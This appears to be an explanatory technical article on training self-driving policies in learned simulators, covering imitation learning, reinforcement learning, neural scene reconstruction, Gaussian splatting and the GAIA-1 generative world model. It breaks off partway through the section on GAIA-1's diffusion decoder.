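# Neural rendering and generative world models as simulators for training driving policies

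## What is a learned driving simulator, and why train a policy in one?

A driving simulator is a program that sends simulated camera images, and sometimes laser-scanner readings, to the software that drives a self-driving car. The software returns a steering command or a planned path, and the simulator moves a simulated car accordingly and produces the next images. In a learned driving simulator, a large part of this program, especially the part that produces images, is trained on recorded drives. There are two main kinds. Neural rendering builds a 3D model of a recorded street and produces sensor images of it from new viewpoints, as UniSim and NeuRAD do. A generative world model, such as GAIA-1, predicts future video from past video and the car's actions.

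The policy is the driving software, a trained program that maps sensor input to a driving action or a planned trajectory. The car it drives is called the ego vehicle. According to Chitta (2026), in *World Modeling for Physical AI*, companies with self-driving cars on the road already reconstruct scenes from their driving logs, alter the traffic in them, and use the results to train or evaluate policies.

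### Why copying good drivers is not enough

Most driving policies are first trained to imitate people. Engineers record human driving, split the recordings into pairs of a situation $s_i$ and the driver's action $a_i$, and train a neural network $\pi$ to output an action close to the driver's in each situation. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) gives the quantity to minimise as the average of $\ell(\pi(s_i), a_i)$ over all pairs, where $\ell$ is typically the squared difference. This method is called behaviour cloning and is the simplest form of imitation learning. Its main advantage is that any car with cameras and a human driver produces more training data.

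This kind of training is open loop, meaning that the next image comes from the recording whatever the policy outputs. Real driving is closed loop, so if the policy steers ten centimetres too far left, the next image shows the road from that position, and the policy has to cope with the change.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows how much damage compounding error can do. Suppose a policy cloned from recordings of a human driver errs in a fraction $\epsilon$ of the situations the driver met. If errors didn't affect later decisions, a drive of $T$ decisions would contain about $T\epsilon$ mistakes. But the first mistake can put the car in a situation the human never met. The recordings don't show what to do there, so the policy may err at every remaining step. Since each step has about an $\epsilon$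 chance of a first mistake, which can lead to up to $T$ mistakes, the expected total can reach $T^2\epsilon$. For a 20-second drive with ten decisions a second and an error rate of one in a thousand, the expected number of mistakes is 0.2 without compounding and up to 40 with it.

If a mistake can be undone in a few steps and the policy is accurate in the situations its own driving leads to, the total error grows only in proportion to $T$. Steering adds a difficulty because it is continuous. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that with continuous actions, the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task if the controlled system is unstable, and that longer recordings do not help.

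Ross and colleagues also proposed a remedy, DAgger (dataset aggregation). The policy drives, an expert supplies the right action for every situation it got into, and engineers add these examples to the training data, retrain the policy and repeat. Their tests included a racing game. Theorists still disagree about why DAgger works so well. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) shows that, in the worst case, querying an expert has no advantage over plain cloning. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) acknowledges that many experiments favour DAgger, but notes that they rarely isolate the effect of the training loss. It adds that the gain may have little to do with the length of the task.

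For driving, the evidence is fairly direct. *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested several published policies on 433 reconstructed scenes in AlpaSim, NVIDIA's open-source closed-loop simulator. A drive scored zero if the car caused a collision, left the road or strayed four metres or more from its route. DrivoR, which had the group's best score on the open-loop benchmark NAVSIM (93.7 out of 100), scored zero in 217 of the 433 scenes. AutoVLA, with 89.5 on NAVSIM, scored zero in 299. Unfamiliar cameras and rendered images may partly explain these zero scores, because the policies ran with their published weights.

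A comparison within a single policy is cleaner. Gao and colleagues adapted openpilot, a production driver-assistance system, using only human recordings, and it scored zero in 91 of 433 scenes. They then added situations that the policy itself had reached in simulation, many with a computed path back to the lane, and the number of scenes with a zero score fell to about 35. Without the recovery paths, performance fell almost to its earlier level. They chose their training recipe using the same 433 scenes, so the count of 35 is probably a little low, but the resulting policy also came third on the hidden test of a public competition.

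### Trial and error, and why it cannot happen in traffic

DAgger needs an expert who knows the right answer. Reinforcement learning needs only a way of scoring what happened. At each time step $t$ the car is in a state $s_t$ (its own position and speed, the road, everyone else on it), the policy chooses an action $a_t$, and a number called the reward, $R_t$, registers how well that went. The return is the sum of the rewards over a drive. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Closed-loop Training for Autonomous Driving*, define as

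$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\bigl[R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \dots + \gamma^T R_T\bigr]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and ten steps a second, a reward ten seconds away counts for about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many drives. $P$ describes how one state leads to the next, which on a real street depends on physics and what other people do. A simulator replaces this with its own $P$, which includes the simulator's errors.

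The reward has to be written by hand and is usually a compromise. Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017), who introduced the widely used CARLA simulator, rewarded speed and progress towards the goal, and penalised collision damage, driving on the pavement and driving in the opposite lane. They trained their policy for 10 million steps, or roughly 12 days of non-stop driving. They considered this little; reinforcement learning commonly uses hundreds of millions of steps, which amounts to months of driving. A policy that is still learning spends much of that time crashing.

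That already rules out practising on public roads, and Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the self-driving company Waabi, add further reasons. They argue that changing the software of a moving car without checking each version is dangerous, that exposing a car to near-accidents so that it can learn from them is unethical, and that waiting for rare events to occur naturally takes far too long. Dosovitskiy and colleagues give the example of a child running into the road, which nobody can stage. Some simple tasks are exceptions. Rahmani and colleagues credit Kendall and co-workers with teaching a real car to follow a lane by reinforcement learning from a single camera, though lane following is much simpler than driving through a busy junction.

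A simulator also lets engineers choose what the policy trains on. In a highway simulator, Zhang and colleagues found that policies learned more from scenes built around one interaction, such as a leading car that brakes or a merge from a ramp, than from ordinary free-flowing traffic. Policies trained on fewer variations of these scenes drove less safely.

In practice the two methods are used in sequence. Chitta describes World Engine, a system whose policy first learns to imitate human drivers and then trains by reinforcement learning on rare, dangerous encounters in reconstructed scenes. The policy then drove 200 kilometres in Shanghai without a human taking over. This is encouraging, but 200 kilometres is too short a distance to reveal much about accidents that happen once in many thousands of kilometres. Chitta thinks the imitation stage is still the main source of improvement.

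### One step of a closed-loop simulator

A single simulated drive is a rollout, and it consists of many short steps, often a tenth of a second each. AlpaSim is a convenient example because NVIDIA built it from separate programs for the driver, the renderer, the traffic, the controller and the physics. With small differences in order, most simulators go through the same round:

1. The policy takes in the latest images and the car's speed and returns an action. In Lao Siji this is a path of eight positions over the next four seconds.
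2. A controller turns the path into steering and braking, and a vehicle model computes where the car ends up. *DecoupleGS* (2026) uses the kinematic bicycle model, a few equations that treat the car as one front and one rear wheel. At 36 km/h the car advances one metre in a tenth of a second.
3. The other road users move. They may repeat their recorded paths, obey rules, or follow a learned traffic model.
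4. The simulator produces the images that the cameras would record from the car's new position.
5. A scoring program checks for collisions, progress and lane position and computes the reward. A crash normally ends the rollout.

The policy then receives the new images, and the cycle repeats. The policy does not need to replan at every time step. In *RECAST* (2026), a simulator that uses reconstructed scenes, the car follows the first few points of its plan before the policy receives new input.

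In both kinds of learned simulator, machine learning does most of its work in the fourth item, the images. The vehicle model, the controller and the reward are nearly always hand-written. (Hand-written parts have faults too. When a plan called for harder braking than the brakes could deliver, AlpaSim's controller steered and spun the car instead, which Gao and colleagues observed in 32 of their 433 scenes before they put a speed layer of their own in between.)

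A generative world model may render the other cars without controlling how they move. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) presents a model that can produce "unpredictable dynamic agent behaviors", but in its closed-loop set-up the map and the other actors' paths are fixed in advance, for instance from a real recording, while AlpaSim keeps track of the ego vehicle. The model receives the map and paths as lines and boxes and generates video to match. Another model might generate the traffic's movements as well.

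The simulator usually stays fixed during reinforcement learning. *X-World 1.6* (2026) describes a published method, RoXDrive, that freezes the world model and trains only the policy, rewarding it for safety, progress, comfort and keeping to the centre of the lane.

### Game engines and the two learned kinds

Before learned simulators, researchers mostly trained driving policies in worlds that people had built by hand, and many still do. CARLA, for example, runs on the video-game engine Unreal Engine 4. For its release, a team of digital artists made 40 buildings, 16 vehicle models, 50 pedestrian models and two towns with a combined 4.3 kilometres of road. A simple hand-written controller keeps the other cars in lane and makes them stop at traffic lights. The exact position of everything in such a world is known, which makes it easy to score the policy, and the policy can drive wherever there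 is road.

A simulator built by hand lacks the variety of real streets. OmniDreams trained on about 21,000 hours of driving from 15 countries, which is more than any team of artists will model. Reconstruction also starts from real streets but covers much less driving. AlpaSim shipped with roughly 900 reconstructed scenes of 20 seconds each, about five hours in all.

*RealEngine* (Jiang, Song and colleagues, 2025) lists realistic sensor data, freedom to take any path and highly diverse traffic among its requirements for a driving simulator. Each kind of simulator is weak on at least one of these requirements.

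| | Game engine | Neural rendering | Generative world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the scene | Artists' 3D models, streets laid out by hand | A recorded drive, turned into a 3D model | A video model trained on many recorded drives |
| Freedom of movement | Anywhere on the map | Near the recorded route | Wide in principle; least reliable for manoeuvres rare in the training data |
| Who controls other road users | Hand-written rules | The recording, rules or a traffic model | Supplied paths, or the video model itself |
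| Typical error | Artificial look, uniform traffic | Distorted images away from the recorded route | Plausible video of something that would not happen |

### The appearance gap and the behaviour gap

Two kinds of simulator error are especially important. The first is the appearance gap, the difference between simulated and real sensor data as it affects the driving software. It is defined by that effect because an image that looks fake to a person may leave the steering unchanged, while one that looks perfect may disrupt it. For example, on a wet road with the sun low ahead, a real camera can record glare that hides the lane marking, while the simulated camera shows a clean white line. A policy that has practised only on the clean line may lose the lane when it meets real glare. To isolate this gap, *Cam2Sim* (2026) feeds the same steering network either CARLA's own images of a reconstructed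 street or neural renderings of it, then compares the driving with the original recording.

The behaviour gap is the difference between how simulated and real road users act and respond. It is clearest in log replay, where other road users follow their recorded paths whatever the ego vehicle does. For example, the human driver in the recording may have passed a crossing at full speed, while the more cautious policy brakes for it. The car behind keeps to its recorded speed and hits the ego vehicle, whereas a real driver would probably have slowed down. A policy trained on enough such scenes, with a penalty for every collision, could learn that braking is dangerous.

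Rules are an improvement because they let the other cars react. DecoupleGS uses two standard rule-based models. The Intelligent Driver Model sets a car's speed from the gap to the car ahead, and MOBIL governs lane changes. But Rahmani and colleagues note that such rules reproduce overall traffic flow better than the variety of individual drivers, some of whom tailgate, hesitate or refuse to let anyone in. *Analyzing Closed-loop Training Techniques for Realistic Traffic Agent Models* (Bitzer, Cimurs and colleagues, 2025) calls realistic traffic agents indispensable for transferring results from simulation to the road.

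### Testing a policy and training one

NVIDIA uses AlpaSim both to score finished policies and to train new ones, though a simulator that is good enough for scoring may not be good enough for training.

A rendering fault might make a parked trailer vanish when the car approaches from an unusual angle, and the collision check might fail with it. If a finished policy triggers the fault once in a thousand rollouts, a test gives one wrong result in a thousand and the average barely changes. In reinforcement learning over 100,000 rollouts, the fault would occur about a hundred times at the initial rate. Each time, the car drives through the trailer, arrives early and earns a higher return than it would by going around, so each update makes the policy slightly more likely to approach from that angle. The policy can eventually learn to do this habitually, even though the behavior is worthless on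 the road. This is called model exploitation, and it happens because training favors whatever scores well, and the formula for expected return doesn't distinguish good driving from a lucky fault in $P$.

A badly chosen score has the same effect as a bad image. On HUGSIM, another simulator of reconstructed streets, the unmodified openpilot had the best no-collision score of the seven policies that Gao and colleagues compared, 0.819 against 0.771 for their own. But it kept stalling, which helped it avoid collisions and meant it completed only 22 per cent of its routes. A reader can see both numbers, but a policy trained only to avoid collisions would have learned to stall. Gao and colleagues guarded against a similar problem in their own training. Their penalty for passing too close to obstacles can bend the planned path sideways but cannot shorten it, so the policy cannot lower the penalty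 by slowing down.

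## How does neural rendering turn a recorded drive into a simulator?

A recorded drive contains images only from the places where the car went, but a simulator also needs images from places where the car might have gone, with the other traffic in new positions. *UniSim* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed how to produce these images from a single recording, and many later systems follow the same basic plan.

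### From one log to a 3D model

Waabi's UniSim takes in one log, the sensor recording of a single drive. The tests used PandaSet, a public collection of 103 drives through San Francisco. Each drive lasts 8 seconds and has 80 front-camera images and readings from a lidar, a rotating laser scanner that measures distances by timing reflected pulses. UniSim also needs the position of the sensors at every moment and a 3D box around each moving road user (an "actor"). Human labellers or tracking software can supply the boxes.

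The boxes divide the scene into a static background and a set of separate actors. Each part gets its own feature grid, a 3D lattice that stores a short list of learned numbers at every point. To describe a point $\mathbf{x}$ in the scene, UniSim interpolates between the nearest lattice points, at several resolutions, and passes the result through a small neural network together with the viewing direction $\mathbf{d}$. The network returns the signed distance $s$ to the nearest surface, which is positive in the air and negative inside an object. It also returns a feature vector $\mathbf{f}$, a list of numbers that describes what the point looks like but isn't yet a colour.

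Most of a street scene is empty space, so UniSim uses lidar points to find regions near surfaces and stores background features only there. Each actor's feature grid is fixed to its bounding box, so moving the box moves the actor.

To render a pixel, UniSim follows a ray from the camera centre $\mathbf{o}$ through that pixel, $\mathbf{r}(t) = \mathbf{o} + t\mathbf{d}$, where $t$ is the distance along the ray. It samples $N$ points on the ray and converts each signed distance into an opacity $\alpha_i = 1/(1+e^{\beta s_i})$, which is near 0 in the air and near 1 inside an object. The number $\beta$ sets how abruptly the opacity rises at the surface. The features then add up as follows:

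$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{r}) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\mathbf{f}_i, \qquad w_i = \alpha_i \prod_{j=1}^{i-1}(1-\alpha_j)$$

This is volume rendering. The product is the share of light that gets past everything in front of point $i$. Suppose a ray meets a car window with opacity 0.2, then a seat with opacity 0.9, then a solid wall. The window gets a weight of 0.2, the seat gets $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$, and the wall gets the remaining 0.08, so the pixel mostly shows the seat.

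UniSim renders a map of features at a lower resolution than the final image, so it needs far fewer rays. A convolutional network, which processes neighbouring pixels together, then turns this map into a full-size colour image.

Lidar works almost the same way. UniSim sends a ray along each laser beam and computes the distance as $D(\mathbf{r}) = \sum_i w_i t_i$, while another small network predicts how strongly the pulse returns. This average can be wrong at see-through objects. If the window in the example is 10 metres away, the seat 11 and the wall 30, the formula gives 12.3 metres, where there is nothing. The later *SplatAD* (2024) therefore reports the distance at which more than half the light has been used up, which here is 11 metres, at the seat. Using the average instead roughly doubled the error of its simulated lidar points.

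Training adjusts the grids and networks together until the rendered images and distances match the recorded ones. After training, leaving out an actor's grid removes that car from the scene, inserting a grid adds one, and changing the box's position over time gives the car a new path. For a new ego path, only $\mathbf{o}$ and $\mathbf{d}$ change. The simulator can make all of these changes at every step of a rollout, as closed-loop driving requires.

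### Filling in what the log never showed

A car driving straight down a road sees most things from a narrow range of angles. UniSim fills in the missing views in several ways.

Most importantly, UniSim uses a shared network to generate every actor's grid from a short code for that actor, rather than learning each grid independently. The log may include the left side of one car and the right side of another, so the network can learn which features usually occur together and fill in a side that was never recorded. UniSim also assumes that a vehicle's left and right sides mirror each other. The convolutional network helps fill smaller gaps using the surrounding pixels. Yang and colleagues also trained a second network to distinguish images rendered at recorded positions from images rendered slightly to one side, and trained UniSim to make the two indistinguishable.

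They tested these additions by moving the simulated camera two metres sideways. No real photograph exists from that position, so they used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of rendered and real images and is better when lower. The basic model scored 153.7. Adding the shared actor network lowered the score to 84.1, and adding the convolutional network lowered it to 78.8. Training against a second network, with a loss that compares images by their general appearance, lowered it to 74.7.

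That last step made the images at recorded positions slightly less accurate, though. Their peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a pixel-by-pixel measure of agreement with the real photograph, fell from 25.99 to 25.63. FID measures whether an image looks like a street, but not whether it looks like the street that was recorded. A plausible car door is probably good enough for training a policy, but a plausible empty pavement may not be if somebody was really standing there behind a van.

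### Modelling the sensor: NeuRAD

*NeuRAD* (Tonderski, Lindström and colleagues, 2024) keeps much of UniSim's design and models the sensors more carefully. Most of the team works at Zenseact, a Swedish developer of driving software.

Many cameras have a rolling shutter, which records the rows of pixels one after another while the car keeps moving. The effect is larger for lidar, where one sweep typically takes a tenth of a second, during which a car at 108 km/h travels three metres. If the model treats each image or sweep as captured at one instant from one point, some of its rays start in the wrong place and pass through objects they should have hit, and training then damages the reconstruction of those objects. NeuRAD gives every ray its own time stamp and moves both the sensor and the other road users to where they were at that moment.

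On average this correction raises PSNR only from 26.77 to 27.26, but in side-camera footage of a fast drive it makes a smeared pole recognisable. *Unified Sensor Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) illustrates how a lidar moving alongside a car can record that car at both the beginning and the end of one sweep, so the car appears twice, at opposite edges of the scan. A faithful simulator has to reproduce this duplication.

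Some lidar pulses are never detected because they pass through a car window, bounce off a wet road or become too weak. This is called ray drop. UniSim trained only on the pulses that returned. Ray drop is hard to model physically because it depends on sensor electronics whose details manufacturers often keep secret, so NeuRAD learns a drop probability for each ray from the data. The datasets list only the returns, so the dropped pulses have to be inferred. The supplement to *NeuRAD* (2024) describes how to work out the fixed angles at which the lidar fires and treat every gap in the pattern as a dropped pulse. On PandaSet, NeuRAD correctly predicted whether the pulse would return for 96.2 per cent of rays, compared with 91.0 per cent for the NeuRAD team's own reimplementation of UniSim, whose code Waabi has not released.

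Including the missing pulses also improved the camera images. Without them, PSNR fell from 27.26 to 25.36, one of the largest drops in the tests. This is probably because a pulse without a return has usually passed through a lot of empty space, so the model can use it to learn which areas to leave empty.

NeuRAD also learns a separate appearance code for each camera, because exposure settings differ between cameras, and it accounts for how a ray widens with distance. Unlike UniSim, it doesn't rely on lidar to decide where surfaces can be. In UniSim, a utility pole that rises above the lidar's field of view ends up in the part of the model that represents the sky, so it would barely shift in the image as the ego vehicle drives past, as though it were kilometres away.

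*DyRAD* (2026) also finds that replacing an idealised sensor with a model of how the measurement is produced has repeatedly improved results across the field. It applies this idea to radar by representing the street as a set of reflecting points and adding the radar's characteristic blur separately.

### Gaussian splatting and the cost of a training run

UniSim and NeuRAD are slow because every ray needs many samples, and every sample needs a grid look-up and a pass through a network. In 2023 Bernhard Kerbl and co-workers published 3D Gaussian splatting (3DGS), which avoids both. It represents the scene as a large number of coloured, semi-transparent ellipsoids with soft edges, called Gaussians. Each has a centre $\boldsymbol{\mu}$, a colour $\mathbf{c}$ that can vary with the viewing direction, a maximum opacity $o$, and a matrix $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}$ that describes its size, shape and orientation.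 Its opacity at a point $\mathbf{x}$ is

$$G(\mathbf{x}) = o\,\exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})^{\top}\boldsymbol{\Sigma}^{-1}(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})\right)$$

which equals $o$ at the centre and fades smoothly outwards.

To produce an image, the renderer projects each ellipsoid onto the image plane, where it becomes a flat, blurry ellipse or "splat". It divides the image into tiles of 16 by 16 pixels, sorts the splats in each tile by distance, and blends them from front to back:

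$$\mathbf{C} = \sum_{i} \mathbf{c}_i\,\alpha_i \prod_{j=1}^{i-1}(1-\alpha_j)$$

This is the same sum as before, except that it adds colours instead of features and $\alpha_i$ is the opacity of the $i$-th splat at that pixel. Empty space contains no Gaussians, so it takes no computation, and a graphics chip can process many tiles at once.

SplatAD, also from Zenseact, applies the method to both cameras and lidar. Its speed comparison on PandaSet includes Street Gaussians, an earlier 3DGS system for traffic scenes, and the NeuRAD group's version of UniSim.

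| System | Method | Camera (million pixels per second) | Lidar (million rays per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniSim (reimplementation) | Feature grids and rays | 11.5 | 0.9 |
| NeuRAD | Feature grids and rays | 9.7 | 1.1 |
| Street Gaussians | 3DGS | 22.8 | 0.2 |
| SplatAD | 3DGS | 121.5 | 19.5 |

A PandaSet image has about two million pixels, so NeuRAD renders roughly five images a second and SplatAD nearly sixty. *HUGSIM* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports 2.6 images per second for NeuRAD, 66.5 for Street Gaussians and 89 for its own 3DGS simulator, all measured on an RTX 3090 graphics card. Street Gaussians runs much faster in this comparison than in SplatAD's, which used another group's implementation. The speed gain from Gaussians evidently depends on the code and the test conditions, but in both comparisons the fastest 3DGS system is more than ten times as fast as NeuRAD.

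Faster rendering is a convenience when testing a finished policy on a few hundred scenes, but it matters much more for reinforcement learning. The early CARLA policy trained for 10 million steps. With one PandaSet-sized image per step, rendering alone would take NeuRAD about 25 days on a single chip and SplatAD about two. For 100 million steps, it would take eight months and 20 days, respectively, and a car with six cameras would need six times as long. A company can spread the work over many chips, but the slower method needs twelve times as many to finish in the same time. RAD, which trained a driving policy by large-scale reinforcement learning in reconstructed streets, used 3DGS. So did *REAP* (2026), which trains a policy to park.

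Splatting is fast, but it projects the whole scene from one camera position, so it can't easily give each ray its own starting point as NeuRAD does. SplatAD approximates the rolling shutter by computing how fast each splat moves across the image and shifting it according to when each row was recorded. This barely slows rendering. Some lidar methods instead trace rays through the Gaussians, and *LiDAR-RT* (2024) reports that one of these is about a hundred times faster than earlier neural lidar rendering.

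### A car moved three metres sideways

Suppose the recorded car drove straight along the right-hand lane, ten metres behind another car for the whole log. In simulation, the policy changes lanes, moving the car three metres to the left. The car's camera is 1.5 metres above the road, has a 60-degree field of view and produces images 1,920 pixels wide. How much of the new image can be reconstructed from the log?

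A building 40 metres ahead is easy to render. The camera's viewing angle changes by about four degrees, and the log contains images of the same wall from many distances, so nearly every pixel there is well supported by recorded data.

The car in front is harder to render. Its rear appears in the log and is about 300 pixels wide in the new image. But the new position also reveals the car's left side, which no recorded image shows. If the car is 4.5 metres long, that side is about 110 pixels wide, so the model has to guess more than a quarter of the car's visible width. UniSim's shared actor network would probably produce a reasonable side. Nothing in training would make a plain Gaussian model place the right ellipsoids there, because errors in that area would not increase its loss.

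The road is the most awkward part because its reconstruction can be wrong even where the log shows it. For example, a piece of lane line might be 1.5 metres to the left of the recorded car and eight metres ahead. If training puts the Gaussian for that white paint 10 per cent too close to the camera, it floats 15 centimetres above the asphalt. It is still on the same line of sight, so the render from the recorded position looks perfect. But if the camera moves three metres to the left, the paint appears about 70 pixels from where it should be, equivalent to a third of a metre on the road at that distance. Other recorded frames limit such errors but don't eliminate them. If neighbouring pieces of paint have different errors, the straight line the policy is supposed to steer by becomes wavy.

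Zhou and colleagues observed this distortion in both NeuRAD and Street Gaussians. Training on depth maps didn't fix it, because misplaced Gaussians can combine into a depth map that looks correct. Instead, they force the Gaussians of the road surface into flat patches, which overlap and can follow a slope. On shifted views, this improved the kernel inception distance, a metric related to FID, from 0.249 to 0.196. On views between the recorded ones, however, PSNR was better without the constraint (28.03 against 27.44), so a developer who chose a model by the usual test on held-out frames would have picked the one that bends lane lines.

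SplatAD's results show a similar reversal. On PandaSet it is clearly more realistic than NeuRAD along the recorded path, with a Fréchet distance of 276 against 377 (computed with different image features, so not comparable with UniSim's figures). Two metres to the side, the gap shrinks to 521 against 541, and at three metres NeuRAD is ahead, with 629 against SplatAD's 647. Three metres is less than a typical lane width, so an ordinary lane change moves the policy far enough for SplatAD, the faster method, to lose its advantage in quality.

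### Pedestrians, brake lights and night

Some failures happen even on the recorded path. UniSim, NeuRAD and SplatAD all treat a moving road user as a rigid object that slides and turns with its box. This works for cars, but a pedestrian's legs swing, and NeuRAD's supplement shows that they blur, which is a weakness when the policy must learn to avoid pedestrians. OmniRe, another 3DGS system, adds a model of the human body to handle such movement, but it first needs software to estimate every person's pose, which takes about 30 minutes per drive.

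Lights that change over time cause a subtler problem. NeuRAD lets a point's colour depend on the viewing direction, which allows for reflections on paintwork and glass. It doesn't let the colour depend on time, so it has no way to represent a brake light coming on. In one of the supplement's examples, the model fitted the brake lights to the viewing angle instead, because the angle happened to change as the lights did in that log. The recorded frames looked about right, but in a simulation from another lane, the lights of the car ahead could go on and off with the ego vehicle's position, whatever the other driver was doing. A policy trained on that simulation might learn to disregard brake lights.

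Several of these problems occur together at night. Long exposures blur moving objects and make thin ones look transparent. A strong lamp produces flare inside the lens, and since the model can only represent light as coming from something in the scene, it fills the air around the lamp with a glowing cloud. The ego vehicle's headlights brighten different parts of the road as it moves, which leaves patches on the reconstructed asphalt. Heavy rain and snow also violate the model's assumptions.

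Inserted cars also need shadows, or they seem to hover. HUGSIM puts a soft dark patch under each one, as if the sun were always directly overhead. To avoid the problem of unseen sides, Zhou and colleagues used more than 100 vehicles from a separate dataset that shows real cars from all sides. These looked better from arbitrary angles than cars taken from the driving logs, but the simulated traffic no longer matches the traffic on the recorded street.

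### Repairing bad views with a video model

A newer approach uses a generative model to clean up views that the reconstruction renders badly. Training examples are hard to find because nobody has a correct photograph from, say, three metres to the left of the recorded path. *ReconDreamer* (2024) stops the training of a reconstruction early and renders the recorded path, which gives blurred images with double outlines that can each be paired with a correct photograph. According to the summary in *ReconDreamer++* (2025), these pairs train a video model called DriveRestorer to turn the bad image into the good one. The reconstruction then renders new paths, DriveRestorer cleans the results, and the cleaned images join the real ones as training data for the reconstruction.

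The repaired images go back into the 3D model, so the video model doesn't have to run during a rollout and the simulator can keep the speed of splatting.

In views six metres to the side of the recorded path, ReconDreamer improved on Street Gaussians by about 30 per cent in FID and 25 per cent in a score for whether vehicles appear where they should. Its gain over DriveDreamer4D, an earlier method that also used a generative model to help train the reconstruction, was much larger. DriveDreamer4D scored at best 0.121 for vehicle position across three underlying reconstructions, and the reported improvement implies about 0.36 for ReconDreamer. A perfect score is 1, so many vehicles in ReconDreamer's views are still misshapen or out of place.

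The training pairs may also not teach quite the right skill. DriveRestorer learns from unfinished reconstructions, which are blurry everywhere, but it then has to repair shifted views, which may be sharp in most places but lack the side of a car. Where the log has no data, it can only draw something likely. Zhou and colleagues also object that such models may draw one object differently from different viewpoints and that they slow down training. Later versions refine the procedure but still can't recover what the log didn't record. ReconDreamer++ keeps the two stages and improves how the 3D model represents scenes with moving traffic, according to *ReconDreamer#* (2026), a later system in the same line.

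### Toolkits

Several groups have combined reconstruction with the other parts of a simulator. HUGSIM offers more than 70 scenes and 400 scenarios through Gymnasium, a standard programming interface for reinforcement learning. It records a collision with the background when too many Gaussians, excluding those that are nearly transparent or belong to the road, lie inside the ego vehicle's bounding box. A stray cloud of Gaussians over the road can therefore cause a false collision. Partly for this reason, Zhou and colleagues added a training step to remove such floating debris.

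*Cam2Sim* does the opposite and brings reconstruction into CARLA. It converts recordings into CARLA scenarios and trains Gaussian models of the surroundings on a workstation with a single consumer graphics card. It leaves the reconstruction of moving objects to future work.

*Language2Drive* (2026), a study of whether driving models follow instructions, dates NVIDIA's AlpaSim to October 2025 in its references. AlpaSim usually renders camera images with NuRec, NVIDIA's neural reconstruction software. It consists of separate programs that can run in different data centres, and it keeps many rollouts going at once so that one can use the renderer while another waits for the policy. *Lao Siji* cites a 2026 NVIDIA guide to continuing a policy's training in closed loop, listed under the name AlpaGym.

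This modular design lets engineers replace the reconstruction altogether. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* describes replacing NuRec with a generative video model. This required changing AlpaSim's main loop, because a video model delivers images in short batches, whereas NuRec can render a single frame on request.

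## How does a generative world model simulate a drive?

A generative world model produces the next images of a drive from the preceding ones and the ego vehicle's movement, using patterns in its training video. It has no stored 3D street to render from. GAIA-1, built by the British driving software developer Wayve, was one of the first large models of this kind and is the easiest to follow step by step.

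### GAIA-1: images become tokens

*GAIA-1* (Hu, Russell and colleagues, 2023) divides the work among three neural networks. A tokenizer with 0.3 billion parameters compresses each camera image, a world model with 6.5 billion predicts the next compressed image, and a video decoder with 2.6 billion turns the predictions back into frames. The training data consisted of about 420 million images from 4,700 hours of driving in London.

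The world model works with 6.25 images per second, each 512 by 288 pixels. The tokenizer turns each image into a grid of 32 by 18 tokens. Each token is one of 8,192 possible codes and roughly represents a patch of 16 by 16 pixels. This shrinks an image from 442 kilobytes to less than one kilobyte. Training also pushes the tokens to match the features of DINO, a general-purpose image network, so that tokens for vehicles resemble one another, as do tokens for road.

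This code represents small objects with few tokens. If the camera has a 60-degree field of view, a pedestrian 50 metres away is about 15 pixels tall in such an image, so one or two tokens have to represent the whole person.

The model also takes text, such as a description of the weather, encoded as 32 tokens per time step. The ego vehicle's action is two numbers, its speed and the curvature of its path.

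### Predicting the next image

The world model is a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, and it learns in the same way, by predicting the next token. Let $\mathbf{z}_t$ stand for the 576 tokens of the image at time $t$, $\mathbf{a}_t$ for the action and $\mathbf{c}_t$ for the text. The probability of a whole video is then a product of single steps:

$$p(\mathbf{z}_{1:T}\mid \mathbf{a},\mathbf{c}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(\mathbf{z}_t \mid \mathbf{z}_{<t},\, \mathbf{a}_{<t},\, \mathbf{c}_{\le t}), \qquad p(\mathbf{z}_t \mid \cdot) = \prod_{i=1}^{576} p(z_{t,i} \mid z_{t,<i},\, \cdot)$$

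In the left-hand equation, each image depends on all earlier images and actions. The right-hand equation describes how the model builds an image token by token, with each token depending on those already chosen. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives each correct token. This penalty is 0.7 when the probability is one half and 4.6 when it is one in a hundred.

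The term $\mathbf{a}_{<t}$ makes this a simulator. In closed loop, the policy receives the image at time $t-1$ and chooses $\mathbf{a}_{t-1}$, and the model then generates $\mathbf{z}_t$. This step replaces $P$, which describes how one state leads to the next, in the formula for expected return.

The model outputs a probability for each of the 8,192 codes, and one must be chosen. Hu and colleagues found that always taking the most likely code produces videos stuck in a loop. Drawing from the full list eventually yields a very unlikely code, and the model then has to continue from an image unlike anything in its training data. They settled on drawing from the 50 most likely codes.

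Because of this random draw, the same opening can lead to different futures, unlike in log replay. In one example, the ego vehicle meets a white car in a narrow street. The white car reverses to make way in one continuation, and in another the ego vehicle slows down and lets it through.

### From tokens to frames

Tokens are too coarse to show to a policy, so the decoder has to fill in the detail. It is a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise. During training, it receives real frames $\mathbf{x}$ mixed with random noise $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$, as $\mathbf{x}^s = \alpha_s\mathbf{x} + \sigma_s\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$, where the noise level $s$ sets the proportions. The network also receives the tokens $\mathbf{z}$ and estimates the noise. In its simplest form, the loss is

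$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \boldsymbol{\epsilon}_\theta(\mathbf{x}^s, s, \mathbf{z}) - \boldsymbol{\epsilon} \rVert^2\right]$$

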